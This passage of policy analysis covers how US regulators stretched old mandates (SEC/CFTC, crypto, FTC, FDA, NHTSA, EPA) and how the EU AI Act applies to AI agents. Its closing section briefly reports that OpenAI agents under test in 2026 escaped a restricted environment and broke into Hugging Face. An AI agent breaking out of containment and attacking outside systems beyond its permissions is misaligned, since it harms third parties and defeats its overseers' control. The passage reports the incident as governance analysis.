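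Members of the Senate agriculture committee raised $41.6 million from finance, insurance and property companies in the 2008 and 2010 election cycles, against $17.6 million from agricultural businesses. This is limited evidence of industry influence, because the financial money was about 18% of everything those senators raised, and financial companies also give to legislators on other committees. Tom Harkin, who chaired the committee, had a legitimate reason to defend the CFTC, since farmers use futures to protect themselves against falling prices. He also sponsored a bill to tighten the rules on derivatives.

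Barney Frank, who gave his name to the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, called the separation of the SEC and the CFTC "the single largest structural defect in our regulatory system". He introduced a bill to merge them in November 2012, a few weeks before he retired. He said that including a merger in the 2010 Act would almost certainly have stopped the whole law from passing (ThinkAdvisor, *Barney Frank Introduces Bill to Merge SEC and CFTC*, 2012). A House subcommittee also recommended a merger that month, because the two agencies had apparently failed to share vital information about MF Global, a broker that collapsed in 2011. According to InvestmentNews' *Proposal to merge SEC, CFTC will go belly up*, leading members of both agriculture committees opposed a merger, and the Senate had already rejected one in the Dodd-Frank debate.

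The people who would have had to vote to end the division of jurisdiction also depended on it. The thrift regulator had no comparable defenders by 2010, after many of the largest thrifts had failed or been sold.

The boundary between the SEC and the CFTC is in most respects an aged mandate. It made sense when one regulator dealt with company shares and the other with grain. Congress could have given financial futures to the SEC in 1974, when currency futures already existed and interest-rate futures were about to appear. Instead it defined "commodity" so broadly that almost any new kind of futures contract would go to the CFTC. The two agencies then disputed who should regulate futures on shares, and Congress banned futures on single companies' shares from 1982 until 2000. When agencies dispute who oversees a product, it can therefore end up either banned or unregulated.

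### Whether a crypto token is a security

Crypto assets are digital tokens that people trade on shared electronic ledgers. Which agency regulates them depends largely on a 1946 Supreme Court case. The W. J. Howey Company sold strips of a Florida orange grove, mostly to people who lived elsewhere, and offered to tend the trees and share the profits. The Court held that the company was selling an investment contract, which the law counts as a security, although the company said it was selling land. Under the resulting Howey test, a security exists when people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

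Suppose a start-up sells tokens to fund a computer network, and buyers hope the company's work will make the tokens more valuable. This looks like the orange grove. Five years later, the company has closed and thousands of unconnected people run the network. Buyers can no longer be relying on the company's efforts, so the token looks more like gold. Jurisdiction over it has arguably moved from the SEC to the CFTC, even though its software may not have changed.

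Much of the regulation disappears with that move. According to the Congressional Research Service, the CFTC regulates futures and swaps on a commodity, but its power over the spot market, where people buy the commodity itself, is mostly limited to fraud and manipulation. The collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in November 2022 illustrates the difference. FTX had used its customers' money, but its small American derivatives exchange, which the CFTC supervised, had kept customers' money separate and remained solvent. This is only suggestive, because FTX ran its main business from the Bahamas, and having one American regulator instead of two would not have moved that business to the United States.

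The SEC sued Ripple, which sells a token called XRP, in December 2020. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres ruled that Ripple's direct sales to institutions, worth about $728 million, were securities transactions because those buyers knew they were financing the company. She ruled that its sales through exchanges were not, because the buyers could not tell whether their money went to Ripple or to another trader. The result was odd for a law meant to protect the public, since it covered professional investors and left out ordinary ones. Within weeks Judge Jed Rakoff, of the same court, rejected the distinction in a case about a different token.

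The SEC's policy then changed with the presidency, as the FCC's had, although the Howey test stayed the same. The agency had sued several large crypto companies under President Biden. In February 2025, a month after President Trump took office, it dropped its case against Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, and soon dropped others. In August 2025, the SEC and Ripple ended their appeals, which left Torres's ruling and a $125 million penalty in place.

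### New laws for crypto

Congress has settled the matter for one kind of token, the stablecoin, whose issuer promises to redeem it for a fixed amount, usually a dollar, and holds cash or safe debt for that purpose. It therefore works much like a money market fund, and holders can run from it in the same way. In March 2023 the stablecoin USDC briefly fell below 90 cents because its issuer had kept part of the reserves at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed.

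President Trump signed the GENIUS Act on 18 July 2025, and it takes effect by January 2027. It requires stablecoin issuers to back their coins fully with safe assets and forbids them to pay interest. Under the Act, a stablecoin from a licensed issuer is neither a security nor a commodity, which ends the contest between the SEC and CFTC over these coins. Banking regulators supervise the issuers, with a state option for those below $10 billion. Congress closed this gap before it caused a disaster on the scale of 2008, but it again made the supervisor depend on the issuer's charter.

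The CLARITY Act would divide most other tokens between the SEC and the CFTC and give the CFTC authority over spot markets. The old division of jurisdiction also affected the bill's passage, because it had to go through both the agriculture and the financial services committees. The House passed it by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025, but on 15 September 2026 it won only 49 of the 60 votes it needed to proceed in the Senate. Disagreements remain over money laundering, payments to stablecoin holders and the crypto businesses of the President's family. Andy Barr, a newly elected Republican senator, wants the agencies to write rules based on the bill, according to MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation* (2026). MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027* (2026) quotes two Democrats who hope to pass a new version after their party takes control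 of Congress in January.

The SEC had already proposed in August 2026 to exempt some tokens from registration. finanzen.ch's *Rückschlag für die Krypto-Regulierung* (2026) reports that Christopher Giancarlo, a former CFTC chairman, is glad the bill failed and thinks the agencies have all the authority they need. He seems to be wrong about the spot market, where the CFTC's lack of power was a main reason for the bill. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, has argued that only a statute can make the rules last, because a later administration could withdraw whatever the agencies adopt.

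Bitcoin appeared in 2009, so American legislators have had more than 17 years to learn about crypto. They know far more about it than they did in 2015, but the industry has also gained political power. By waiting, Congress has avoided writing an early and possibly mistaken definition of a token into law, but the SEC and the courts have had to work with a 1946 definition of an investment contract.

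### One regulator or several

Britain had a single financial regulator and its banks still failed, which is evidence against blaming divided jurisdiction for the failures of 2008. It had merged nine regulators into the Financial Services Authority, which supervised banks, insurers and securities firms. In September 2007 depositors queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that had borrowed much of its money from financial markets. The Authority had full jurisdiction over the bank, and its own review later found that it had supervised the bank badly. A year after the run, the government had to rescue much larger banks, including the Royal Bank of Scotland.

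The British system was not perfectly unified, because the Bank of England handled emergency lending and the Treasury decided on rescues, but no gap in jurisdiction hid Northern Rock from its supervisor. Hennessey (2011) argues in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey, Commissioner* that the credit bubble appeared in Europe as well as the United States and so needs an explanation that covers both. America's mixture of agencies therefore cannot be the main explanation, though it may still explain why nobody was counting AIG's swaps.

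In 2013 Britain replaced the Financial Services Authority with two regulators. One checks that banks and insurers are sound, and the other checks how financial companies treat customers and behave in markets. A large bank answers to both and cannot escape either by renaming a product.

Having several agencies also has advantages. According to GAO, state regulators and consumer groups say that a second agency can act when the first is slow, and that states often move faster. In September 2008 New York's insurance regulator announced that it would treat some credit default swaps as insurance from the following January. It suspended the plan when federal agencies promised to act, and the Dodd-Frank Act later barred states from regulating swaps as insurance. New York acted late, but it was prepared to use an authority that Congress had taken from the SEC and CFTC. Several agencies provide this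 protection only where their powers overlap, because if each has exclusive control of its own products, no other agency can step in when one fails or when a product belongs to none of them.

GAO observed before the crisis that the right structure cannot ensure good supervision without the right people and tools. The failures of AIG's thrift regulator and Northern Rock's British supervisors support this, since both had the authority to intervene but did not understand the danger in time.

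Financial regulators already oversee some AI through the companies that use it. The Congressional Research Service notes that faulty trading algorithms have sometimes disrupted markets when no human was supervising them. If one AI model trades both wheat futures and company shares, the CFTC oversees the futures trading and the SEC oversees the share trading. A country that divided all AI oversight by sector would have to decide who examines the model itself. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's record suggests that a committee of sector regulators would need the power to act on what it finds.

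## Regulators that stretched an old mandate to a new technology

In 2008, New York planned to treat some credit default swaps as insurance. This was an attempt at conversion, in which an agency puts an old mandate to a new use. Conversion is the main evidence against the premise that mandates are hard to change, because an agency can do it without the legislature amending the law.

Four federal agencies have tried to stretch old mandates to cover data security, medical software, automated cars and greenhouse gases. Two of them also lost in the Supreme Court when they tried the same with tobacco and power plants.

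### The FTC, data security and AI products

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to stop unfair methods of competition. It chose not to list those methods because "there is no limit to human inventiveness in this field", as the legislators who settled the text explained. In 1938 Congress added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which protects consumers directly. Since 1994, a practice has counted as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

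From 2005 the FTC used the ban on unfair practices against companies that had been careless with customers' data. *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015), by the law firm Wiley, reports more than 50 such actions by August 2015. Most of the companies settled, according to JD Supra, so for ten years no appeals court had to decide whether careless security was an unfair practice.

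The hotel company Wyndham refused to settle with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) after hackers broke into its computers three times in 2008 and 2009. Cooley's *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC's Data Security Enforcement Authority* (2015) reports alleged damage of more than 619,000 compromised payment cards and $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. Wyndham argued that after setting the FTC's mandate, Congress had passed separate privacy laws for credit reports, banks and children's websites, which would have been unnecessary if the FTC could already regulate data security. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument in August 2015, as Alston & Bird's *Third Circuit Affirms FTC's Authority to Regulate Data Security* explains. The court also let the FTC sue without first writing rules on what counts as adequate security. It did not decide whether Wyndham had been careless,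 and the company settled that December.

The FTC's coverage has expanded more than its powers. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required the company to make its data security reasonable without specifying how. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC's power to seek injunctions did not allow it to make companies repay their customers, although the FTC had used the power that way for decades. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

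The FTC has applied the same words to AI. In December 2023 it accused Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for five years. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay of selling a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work was as good as a human lawyer's. It also issued an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, but cancelled it in December 2025, after President Trump's appointees had taken over the agency. They argued that a tool is not unlawful merely because somebody could misuse it.

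The FTC can also order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. This power may be the FTC's most useful one for a new technology, because it lets staff learn about a product before deciding whether anyone has broken the law.

### The FDA and medical software

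The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated medical devices since 1938. A device is any instrument, machine, "contrivance" or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the body's structure or functions. Because the definition depends on intended use, a program that looks for tumours in scans can be a device even if much the same program for sorting holiday photographs is not.

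The FDA first dealt with software as part of machines. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, partly because of programming errors, and the FDA treated it as a defective device. Later the agency applied the definition of a device to programs sold on their own. Congress largely accepted this in 2016, when it excluded several kinds of low-risk software, such as programs for hospital administration, and left the rest with the FDA. By 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI.

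The approval process was harder to adapt than the definition. It was designed for devices that stayed as the FDA had approved them, so a manufacturer that changed one significantly usually had to apply again. A company that wanted to retrain its tumour detector every month on new scans might have to file twelve applications a year, or it might leave patients with an outdated program to avoid the paperwork.

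The FDA's answer was the predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes which changes it will make, how it will test them and what results would be good enough. Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that if the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the company may make those changes without another application. A change that is outside the plan or fails its tests still needs a new application.

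According to MedPath's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA introduced the idea of a predetermined change control plan in a 2019 paper, and Congress put it into law in 2022. The agency had already accepted a few such plans, but the statute removed any doubt that a company could lawfully skip an application. The FDA's detailed advice on writing a plan, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is based on the new provision. Three years is fast for a change to a statute, and the companies affected wanted this one, as they did with Nevada's definition of driverless cars.

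### NHTSA and automated cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) works under a 1966 law that protects the public from unreasonable risks in the design, construction or performance of motor vehicles. Manufacturers certify their own cars and do not need approval before selling them. NHTSA can demand reports, and it can order a recall if a car has a safety defect.

By 2021 many new cars could steer and control their speed while a driver supervised, and companies were testing cars that needed no driver. NHTSA acknowledges that it had few timely sources of information about these cars' crashes, and that manufacturers were inconsistent in what they reported. The House passed a bill on self-driving cars in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it.

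On 29 June 2021, NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes, the most serious within 24 hours, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covered both driver assistance and driverless cars. NHTSA relied on its existing general power to demand information about vehicle safety, as stated in the opening lines of its *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021).

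The first batch of reports, published in June 2022, included 392 crashes involving driver assistance over about ten months, 273 of them in Teslas. NHTSA warned against using these numbers to rank manufacturers. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while another manufacturer might hear of a crash only if a customer complained. The reports also left out how many miles each company's cars had driven. NHTSA could use the reports to decide which crashes to investigate, but not to establish whether automated cars were safer than others.

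In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. The investigation that led to the recall began with crashes into parked emergency vehicles, so the recall can't be credited entirely to the order. Tesla sent the cars a software update, and four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is better evidence for the order. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, which it would have had no duty to send without the order, and later paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

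NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes and don't have to report some minor ones. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) quotes the agency's chief counsel as saying manufacturers would "spend less time on unnecessary process". NHTSA has continued to enforce the 1966 law, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 robotaxis that could drive past stopped school buses.

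The technical standards have stretched less well, because NHTSA wrote many of them for cars with a driver. A robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption, and the statute limits a manufacturer to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year, a cap that only Congress can raise. Designers of unusual reactors had the same difficulty with the NRC's staffing rule, but without such a cap.

### The EPA and greenhouse gases

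The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for "any air pollutant" from new motor vehicles that the agency judges to contribute to air pollution likely to endanger public health or welfare. The legislators who wrote this in 1970 were thinking mostly about smog.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not want to stretch its mandate, and in 2003 it refused to regulate carbon dioxide from cars. Massachusetts and others took it to court, and the Supreme Court ruled against the agency five to four in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). Justice Stevens wrote that Congress had used broad language in "an intentional effort to confer the flexibility necessary to forestall" obsolescence. In 2009 the EPA formally found that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and the next year it issued its first greenhouse gas standards for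 cars.

Other parts of the Clean Air Act fitted greenhouse gases badly. The Supreme Court explained in *UARG v. EPA* that the Act required permits for factories and other fixed sources that could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of source. Only large plants emit that much sulphur dioxide, but heating a big apartment building can emit that much carbon dioxide. The EPA estimated that applications for one kind of permit would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, so it raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to at least 75,000 tons.

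In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not rewrite a clear numerical threshold in a statute, but it let the agency control greenhouse gases at plants that already needed permits for other pollutants. Those plants produced 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from fixed sources, so the EPA kept almost all of the 86% it had hoped to cover.

Congress neither approved nor stopped the EPA's regulation of greenhouse gases. In 2011 an amendment to remove the agency's authority over them won 50 votes in the Senate, ten short of what it needed. Legislative gridlock that keeps an outdated mandate in place can evidently also protect a new use of it, as long as the agency wants to keep that use.

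On 12 February 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 endangerment finding for greenhouse gases and abolished all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. In *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency argues that Congress never gave it power to regulate cars to address global climate change. JD Supra's *EPA Repeals Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Standards and the Underlying Endangerment Finding* notes that the EPA had also proposed challenging the science but did not rely on that argument in the end. Lotshaw's *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding* (2026) reports that on 5 October an appeals court refused to suspend the repeal while opponents challenge it. The use of the Clean Air Act to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles, which the Supreme Court had accepted and which lasted 16 years, may therefore end without any change to the Act.

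### Tobacco, power plants and the major questions doctrine

In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes. Nicotine affects the body's functions, and the agency had evidence that manufacturers intended it to, so a cigarette seemed to fit the definition of a drug-delivery device. The FDA issued rules to keep tobacco from children.

The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000 by five votes to four, mainly because the FDA would have had to ban cigarettes if they were devices, rather than because they fell outside the definition. The Act lets the FDA allow a device only if it is reasonably safe and effective, which no cigarette is. But Congress had evidently meant cigarettes to stay on sale, having passed six laws on tobacco since 1965, mostly about labels and advertising. The FDA had also told Congress for decades that it had no authority over cigarettes.

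Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, after a nine-year delay, with powers that fitted the product. The law created a separate category for tobacco products, with a test based on public health instead of safety, and prohibited the agency from banning all cigarettes.

The second failure was the Clean Power Plan, which the EPA issued in 2015 under a part of the Clean Air Act that requires it to base limits for existing plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA had always taken this to mean measures that made a plant run more cleanly. Now it counted shifting generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power as a "system". No existing coal plant could meet the resulting limits by improving its own equipment. The EPA projected that coal's share of electricity would fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% in 2030.

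The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016 and ruled against it in 2022, by six votes to three, under the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, if an agency claims an extraordinary power of great economic and political significance, a plausible reading is not enough, and the agency must point to "clear congressional authorization". The official summary that accompanies Justia's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022) lists what made the Court suspicious:

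- The EPA had rarely used this provision since 1970, and never in this way.
- The plan would have changed the country's whole mix of power generation.
- The EPA had admitted that running the electricity grid was outside its traditional expertise.
- Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected a trading scheme for carbon emissions, which the plan would have encouraged.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), the Court traced the idea to earlier cases, including the tobacco decision, but had never used the doctrine's name before. The decision depended far more on how much power the EPA claimed than on what the plan would have achieved. Coal's share had fallen to about 20% by 2022 without the plan.

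The limits of the major questions doctrine remain unclear. The law professor Jonathan Adler complains in *West Virginia v. EPA* that the Court gave lower courts little guidance on what counts as a major question. In February 2026 the Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency law. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports that only two other justices joined the part of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion that relied on the doctrine. Three more reached the same result without it, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The Yale Journal on Regulation concludes that most of the justices won't apply the doctrine just because a question is important. An agency with an unusual but well-established power may therefore be somewhat safer from it.

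The EPA tried again in 2024 with a rule based largely on capturing carbon at the plants themselves. Under President Trump, it repealed most of that rule in September 2026, mainly because it judged the technology too expensive and not ready in time. It also proposed to end all its remaining greenhouse gas limits for power plants, arguing that the Act does not authorise them. In a fact sheet, EPA (2026) estimates that the repeal saves up to $310 billion and the wider proposal only $370 million more over 20 years.

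The wider proposal could still matter more in the long run. Courts continue to give agencies some latitude on technical facts, but since *Loper Bright* in 2024 they decide for themselves what a statute means. National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) points out that if a court accepted the EPA's narrow reading, the resulting limit would last longer than one based on any finding about technology. A future EPA could revisit the cost of carbon capture, but it would then have to persuade the Supreme Court or Congress to restore its authority.

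### Why some attempts lasted

| New use | What the old words covered | What the agency did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, data security | Practices that harm consumers unfairly | Sued one company at a time | An appeals court agreed in 2015 |
| FDA, software | Articles intended for medical use | Reviewed one product at a time | Congress mostly accepted it in 2016 and adapted the process in 2022 |
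| NHTSA, automated cars | Unreasonable risks from vehicles | Demanded reports and recalls | In force, though looser since 2025 |
| EPA, car emissions | Pollutants that endanger the public | Set national standards | The Supreme Court accepted the reading in 2007, and the EPA withdrew it in 2026 |
| FDA, tobacco | Articles intended to affect the body | Issued national rules | Failed in 2000, and Congress supplied the power in 2009 |
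| EPA, power plants | The "best system" for reducing emissions | Tried to change the mix of generation | Failed in 2022 |

Regulators needed broadly worded mandates to cover new technologies. The FTC could not have regulated data security if Congress had instead listed the practices considered unfair in 1914, just as the Audio Home Recording Act could not cover the MP3 player. All four agencies had mandates based on a harm or a use, with little about how a product works. But the mandate in the tobacco case was just as broad, so broad wording cannot explain why some attempts failed.

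The duties that came with coverage made more difference than the breadth of the definitions. When careless security counted as unfair, the FTC only had to sue careless companies. But counting cigarettes as devices would have required the FDA to ban them, and counting carbon dioxide as a pollutant would have required apartment buildings to get permits. In each case the mandate could cover the new subject, and problems arose when its powers or methods didn't suit that subject. Founders who want a mandate to stretch therefore need to check both whether its definitions are wide enough and what their law will require for systems they haven't imagined.

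The power to demand information also helped, especially for NHTSA. An agency can require crash reports, for example, without committing itself to taking cars off the road, and the reports give staff the facts they need for stronger measures.

Acting case by case kept the stakes of each dispute low. If Wyndham had won, the FTC would have lost a valuable power, but no industry had reorganized to comply with a new national rule. The approach is also slow. Ten years passed between the FTC's first complaints and the Wyndham decision, and both the FTC and NHTSA usually act after someone has been harmed. Like lawsuits, this approach would come too late for an engineered epidemic.

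The last two conditions, modest stakes and a tolerant legislature, are hard to separate. Congress had left the FTC's work on data security alone and had accepted most of the FDA's work on software. It had passed its own laws on tobacco and rejected a carbon trading scheme. Those two disputes also involved the most money. The car standards are an exception, because they affected a huge industry and still lasted 16 years.

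If the FTC declared it an unfair practice to release a powerful chatbot without an FTC licence, a court would probably reject the policy, much as the Supreme Court rejected the Clean Power Plan. An untested model might well be likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they cannot avoid. But the FTC has never run such a licensing system, the decision would affect some of the country's largest companies, and Congress did not adopt a licensing plan that two senators proposed in 2023. The FTC would have much clearer authority to sue a company for lying about its safety tests.

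Stretching an old mandate is therefore least reliable for the power to stop a release, which is the power that people worried about catastrophic AI most want a government to have. If a legislature wants the Model Testing Office to have that power, the founding law should state it plainly. The law can still avoid tying the power to one kind of technology, for instance by covering any AI system that could help people kill on a large scale.

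### Cases that never reached a court

*Old Statutes, New Problems* (Freeman and Spence, 2014) links this kind of improvisation to a polarised Congress, which passes few new laws and so leaves agencies to fit new problems into old statutes. A review of the article in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, opens with a much older example. The Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899 protected shipping, partly by banning the dumping of "refuse matter" in navigable waters. Officials used it to protect shipping for about two-thirds of a century, and then around 1970 the federal government began using it against factory pollution. In 1972 Congress passed the Clean Water Act, which replaced the improvised permits under the 1899 Act with a proper system.

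These examples show that conversion is possible, but not how often it works. Disputes become famous when a lot of money is involved and somebody sues. Scholars have little to study when an agency applies an old rule to a new product and nobody objects, or when an agency's lawyers advise it not to try. The six cases here could therefore make conversion look either harder or easier than it usually is.

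The six cases are also too few to test the explanation drawn from them. With six outcomes and about as many conditions, several other explanations would fit equally well, including the judges' political views. All six cases come from the United States, where courts have unusual power over agencies and Congress often cannot agree. A victory in court does not mean that the public became safer, since nobody knows, for example, how many data breaches the FTC prevented.

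The four agencies' mandates were mostly old, and Congress had written them for familiar industries. Cars had been common for half a century when Congress passed the 1966 law, so its drafters knew which harms to name and which powers had been missing. The founders of an AI institution have much less experience to draw on and may not write a mandate that lasts as long. But NHTSA could demand crash reports in 2021 only because it already had the legal power, the investigators and a system for handling recalls. A country without a car safety agency would have had to create one first.

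## What the first AI institutions have fixed and what they have not

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and the European Union's AI Act became law the following summer. No statute sets the institutes' mandates, so a minister can change their purpose with an announcement. Changing the AI Act takes a vote of the European Parliament and the agreement of the member states' governments, so of the early AI mandates, those in the Act are the most likely to lock in.

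American states have passed laws of their own. California's transparency law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has laws on particular uses of AI, including one that forbids employers from using it in ways that discriminate and one that bans therapy by chatbot.

| Body or law | What only legislators can change | What an agency can change | What the executive decides |
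|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and AI Office | The systems and models covered, the duties, the bans, the Office's powers | The compute threshold, guidance, acceptance of codes of practice | The Office's staffing and which cases it pursues |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its funding | Its tests and research | Its purpose, its name and whether it exists |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Its funding | Its tests and its agreements with companies | Its purpose, its name and whether it exists |
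| California's SB 53 | The developers covered, what they must publish and report | Very little | How strictly the state enforces it |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developers covered, what they must publish and report | Details of reporting, through a new office in the state's financial regulator | How strictly the state enforces it |
| Illinois's laws on uses | The banned uses | How employers tell workers about AI | How strictly the state enforces them |

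The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission set it up by its own decision in January 2024, much as Britain and the United States set up their institutes. Legislators have since written many of the Office's powers into the AI Act, so a future Commission could leave it short of staff but could not easily assign its work to another body.

SB 53 requires a large developer to write and follow a safety plan, but it leaves most of the methods to the developer and prescribes no tests. The developer can change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) describes how Anthropic used similar freedom in February 2026, when it cited competitive pressure and dropped a categorical promise not to train models above certain capability levels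 without proven safeguards. A law like SB 53 will not lock in an outdated test, but it lets each company decide when its own tests are outdated.

### A product-safety law with models added

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it treated AI as a product, to be regulated much as European law regulates toys and lifts. The manufacturer decides what the product is for, checks it against safety requirements before selling it, and answers to inspectors afterwards. As with the FDA's medical devices, much depends on intended use. For example, a program is high-risk if its maker intends it for choosing job applicants.

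*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, points out that general-purpose models have no single intended use and that the first draft of the EU's AI Act did not cover them. The rules added late for these models still follow the logic of product safety, because a developer's duties begin when it places a model on the European market.

The duties under the AI Act depend on the model and what the company does with it, rather than on what kind of company it is. Suppose a company sells one model in Europe and keeps a stronger one for its own engineers. A law that regulated large AI developers themselves would cover how the company handles both models. The AI Act applies to the stronger model only if the company does something with it that counts as placing it on the market or putting it into service.

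Legislators left most of the methods out of the Act. European standards bodies were to write the technical requirements for high-risk systems, and independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Critics of detailed statutes recommend this approach, but the standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to supervise companies. By 2025, companies faced duties that would start in August 2026 and had no agreed way to meet them. Leaving the methods open made the Act easier to update but lengthened the time needed to put it into effect.

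### The amendments of July 2026

The Commission proposed amendments to the Act on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the member states agreed on them on 7 May 2026, and they took effect on 27 July, according to Fazlioglu in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The amendments went from proposal to law in just over eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made changes in several directions:

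- It postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.
- It weakened a duty to make sure that staff understand AI. Companies now have to take measures to support this, but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.
- It banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children, from December 2026.
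- It made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office may enter the company's premises in the Union, question staff, order access to a system and impose fines.

Fazlioglu observes that the Act's overall structure is intact. Legislators did not change the duties on general-purpose models or the exemptions for research and testing. That is hardly their fault, since they reached agreement two months before the public learned of the year's most serious incident with AI agents.

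Nevada's repair of its driverless-car law suggested that rules that cover too much get fixed sooner than rules that cover too little. The postponement and the weaker training duty fit that pattern, but the ban on sexual images quickly closed a gap. The victims were easy to recognise, and few companies wanted to defend the products in public. Gaps that spare large and respected companies may take longer to close.

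The amendments also show that a statute can do little to guarantee capacity. They require the Union to give the AI Office "adequate resources", but this does not override the ordinary budget procedure. The Office now has a legal right to inspect an AI company, but whether it has inspectors who can understand what they find depends on a budget that legislators set separately.

### Whether the Act covers AI agents

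The Act does not define an AI agent, but the European Commission's help desk for the Act explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will usually count as an AI system too. The Act therefore usually covers agents, even though its drafters in 2021 had hiring software in mind. Its broad definitions have worked as the FTC's broad wording did for data security.

The classification by intended purpose fits agents less well. The same agent can book flights and screen job applicants, and its developer may not have intended either. The developer can forbid its use for hiring, but a customer who uses it for hiring anyway takes on the developer's duties for a high-risk system, probably without knowing enough about the model to fulfil them.

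Whether the EU AI Act covers agents that a company keeps for its own use is a more difficult legal question. Pistillo (2025) analyses it in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* for Apollo Research, which tests AI models. He considers the question open but finds the arguments for coverage stronger than they first appear.

The Act applies to an AI system once somebody puts it into service, which includes supplying it for one's "own use in the Union". It therefore seems to cover an agent that a developer's staff use in a European office. The rules for general-purpose models look narrower, because they start only when a developer places a model on the market. The definition of such a model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point.

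However, the Act contains recitals, which are explanatory passages that guide judges but cannot override the articles. According to one, a developer that builds its own model into its own system, and puts that system into service, has placed the model on the market. A model can do little inside a company without tools, permissions and a way for staff to give it instructions, and once it has those, it is part of a system. Pistillo concludes that the Act would then cover almost every internal model that is useful enough to worry about.

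The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company whose agents write much of the code for its next commercial model would have trouble arguing that this work is not essential to a product. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most powerful models. The Commission's *General FAQ* also counts some internal use as placing a model on the market.

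A further exemption covers AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law to separate this from product research. In that law, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with small quantities, while product research means developing a product or improving its manufacture. By analogy, a small model trained only to study how neural networks work would be exempt, but an agent that makes the company's training runs more efficient would not. Pistillo admits that the analogy has limits, since some pure science is done at large scale and a discovery made out of curiosity may soon end up in a product.

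If judges accept his reading, the Act already covers agents inside AI companies, and no new legislation is needed. That would be a successful conversion of a product law. But his argument uses a recital to widen the apparent meaning of an article, which is a weak basis for supervising some of the world's richest companies.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

In 2026, AI agents under test attacked computers outside the companies that were testing them. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability in an environment with restricted internet access. According to the German broadcaster DW, the models used a lot of computing power to find a way to the open internet, then chose Hugging Face as a place to look for help with the test. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models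 Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) records that the models stole no customer data.

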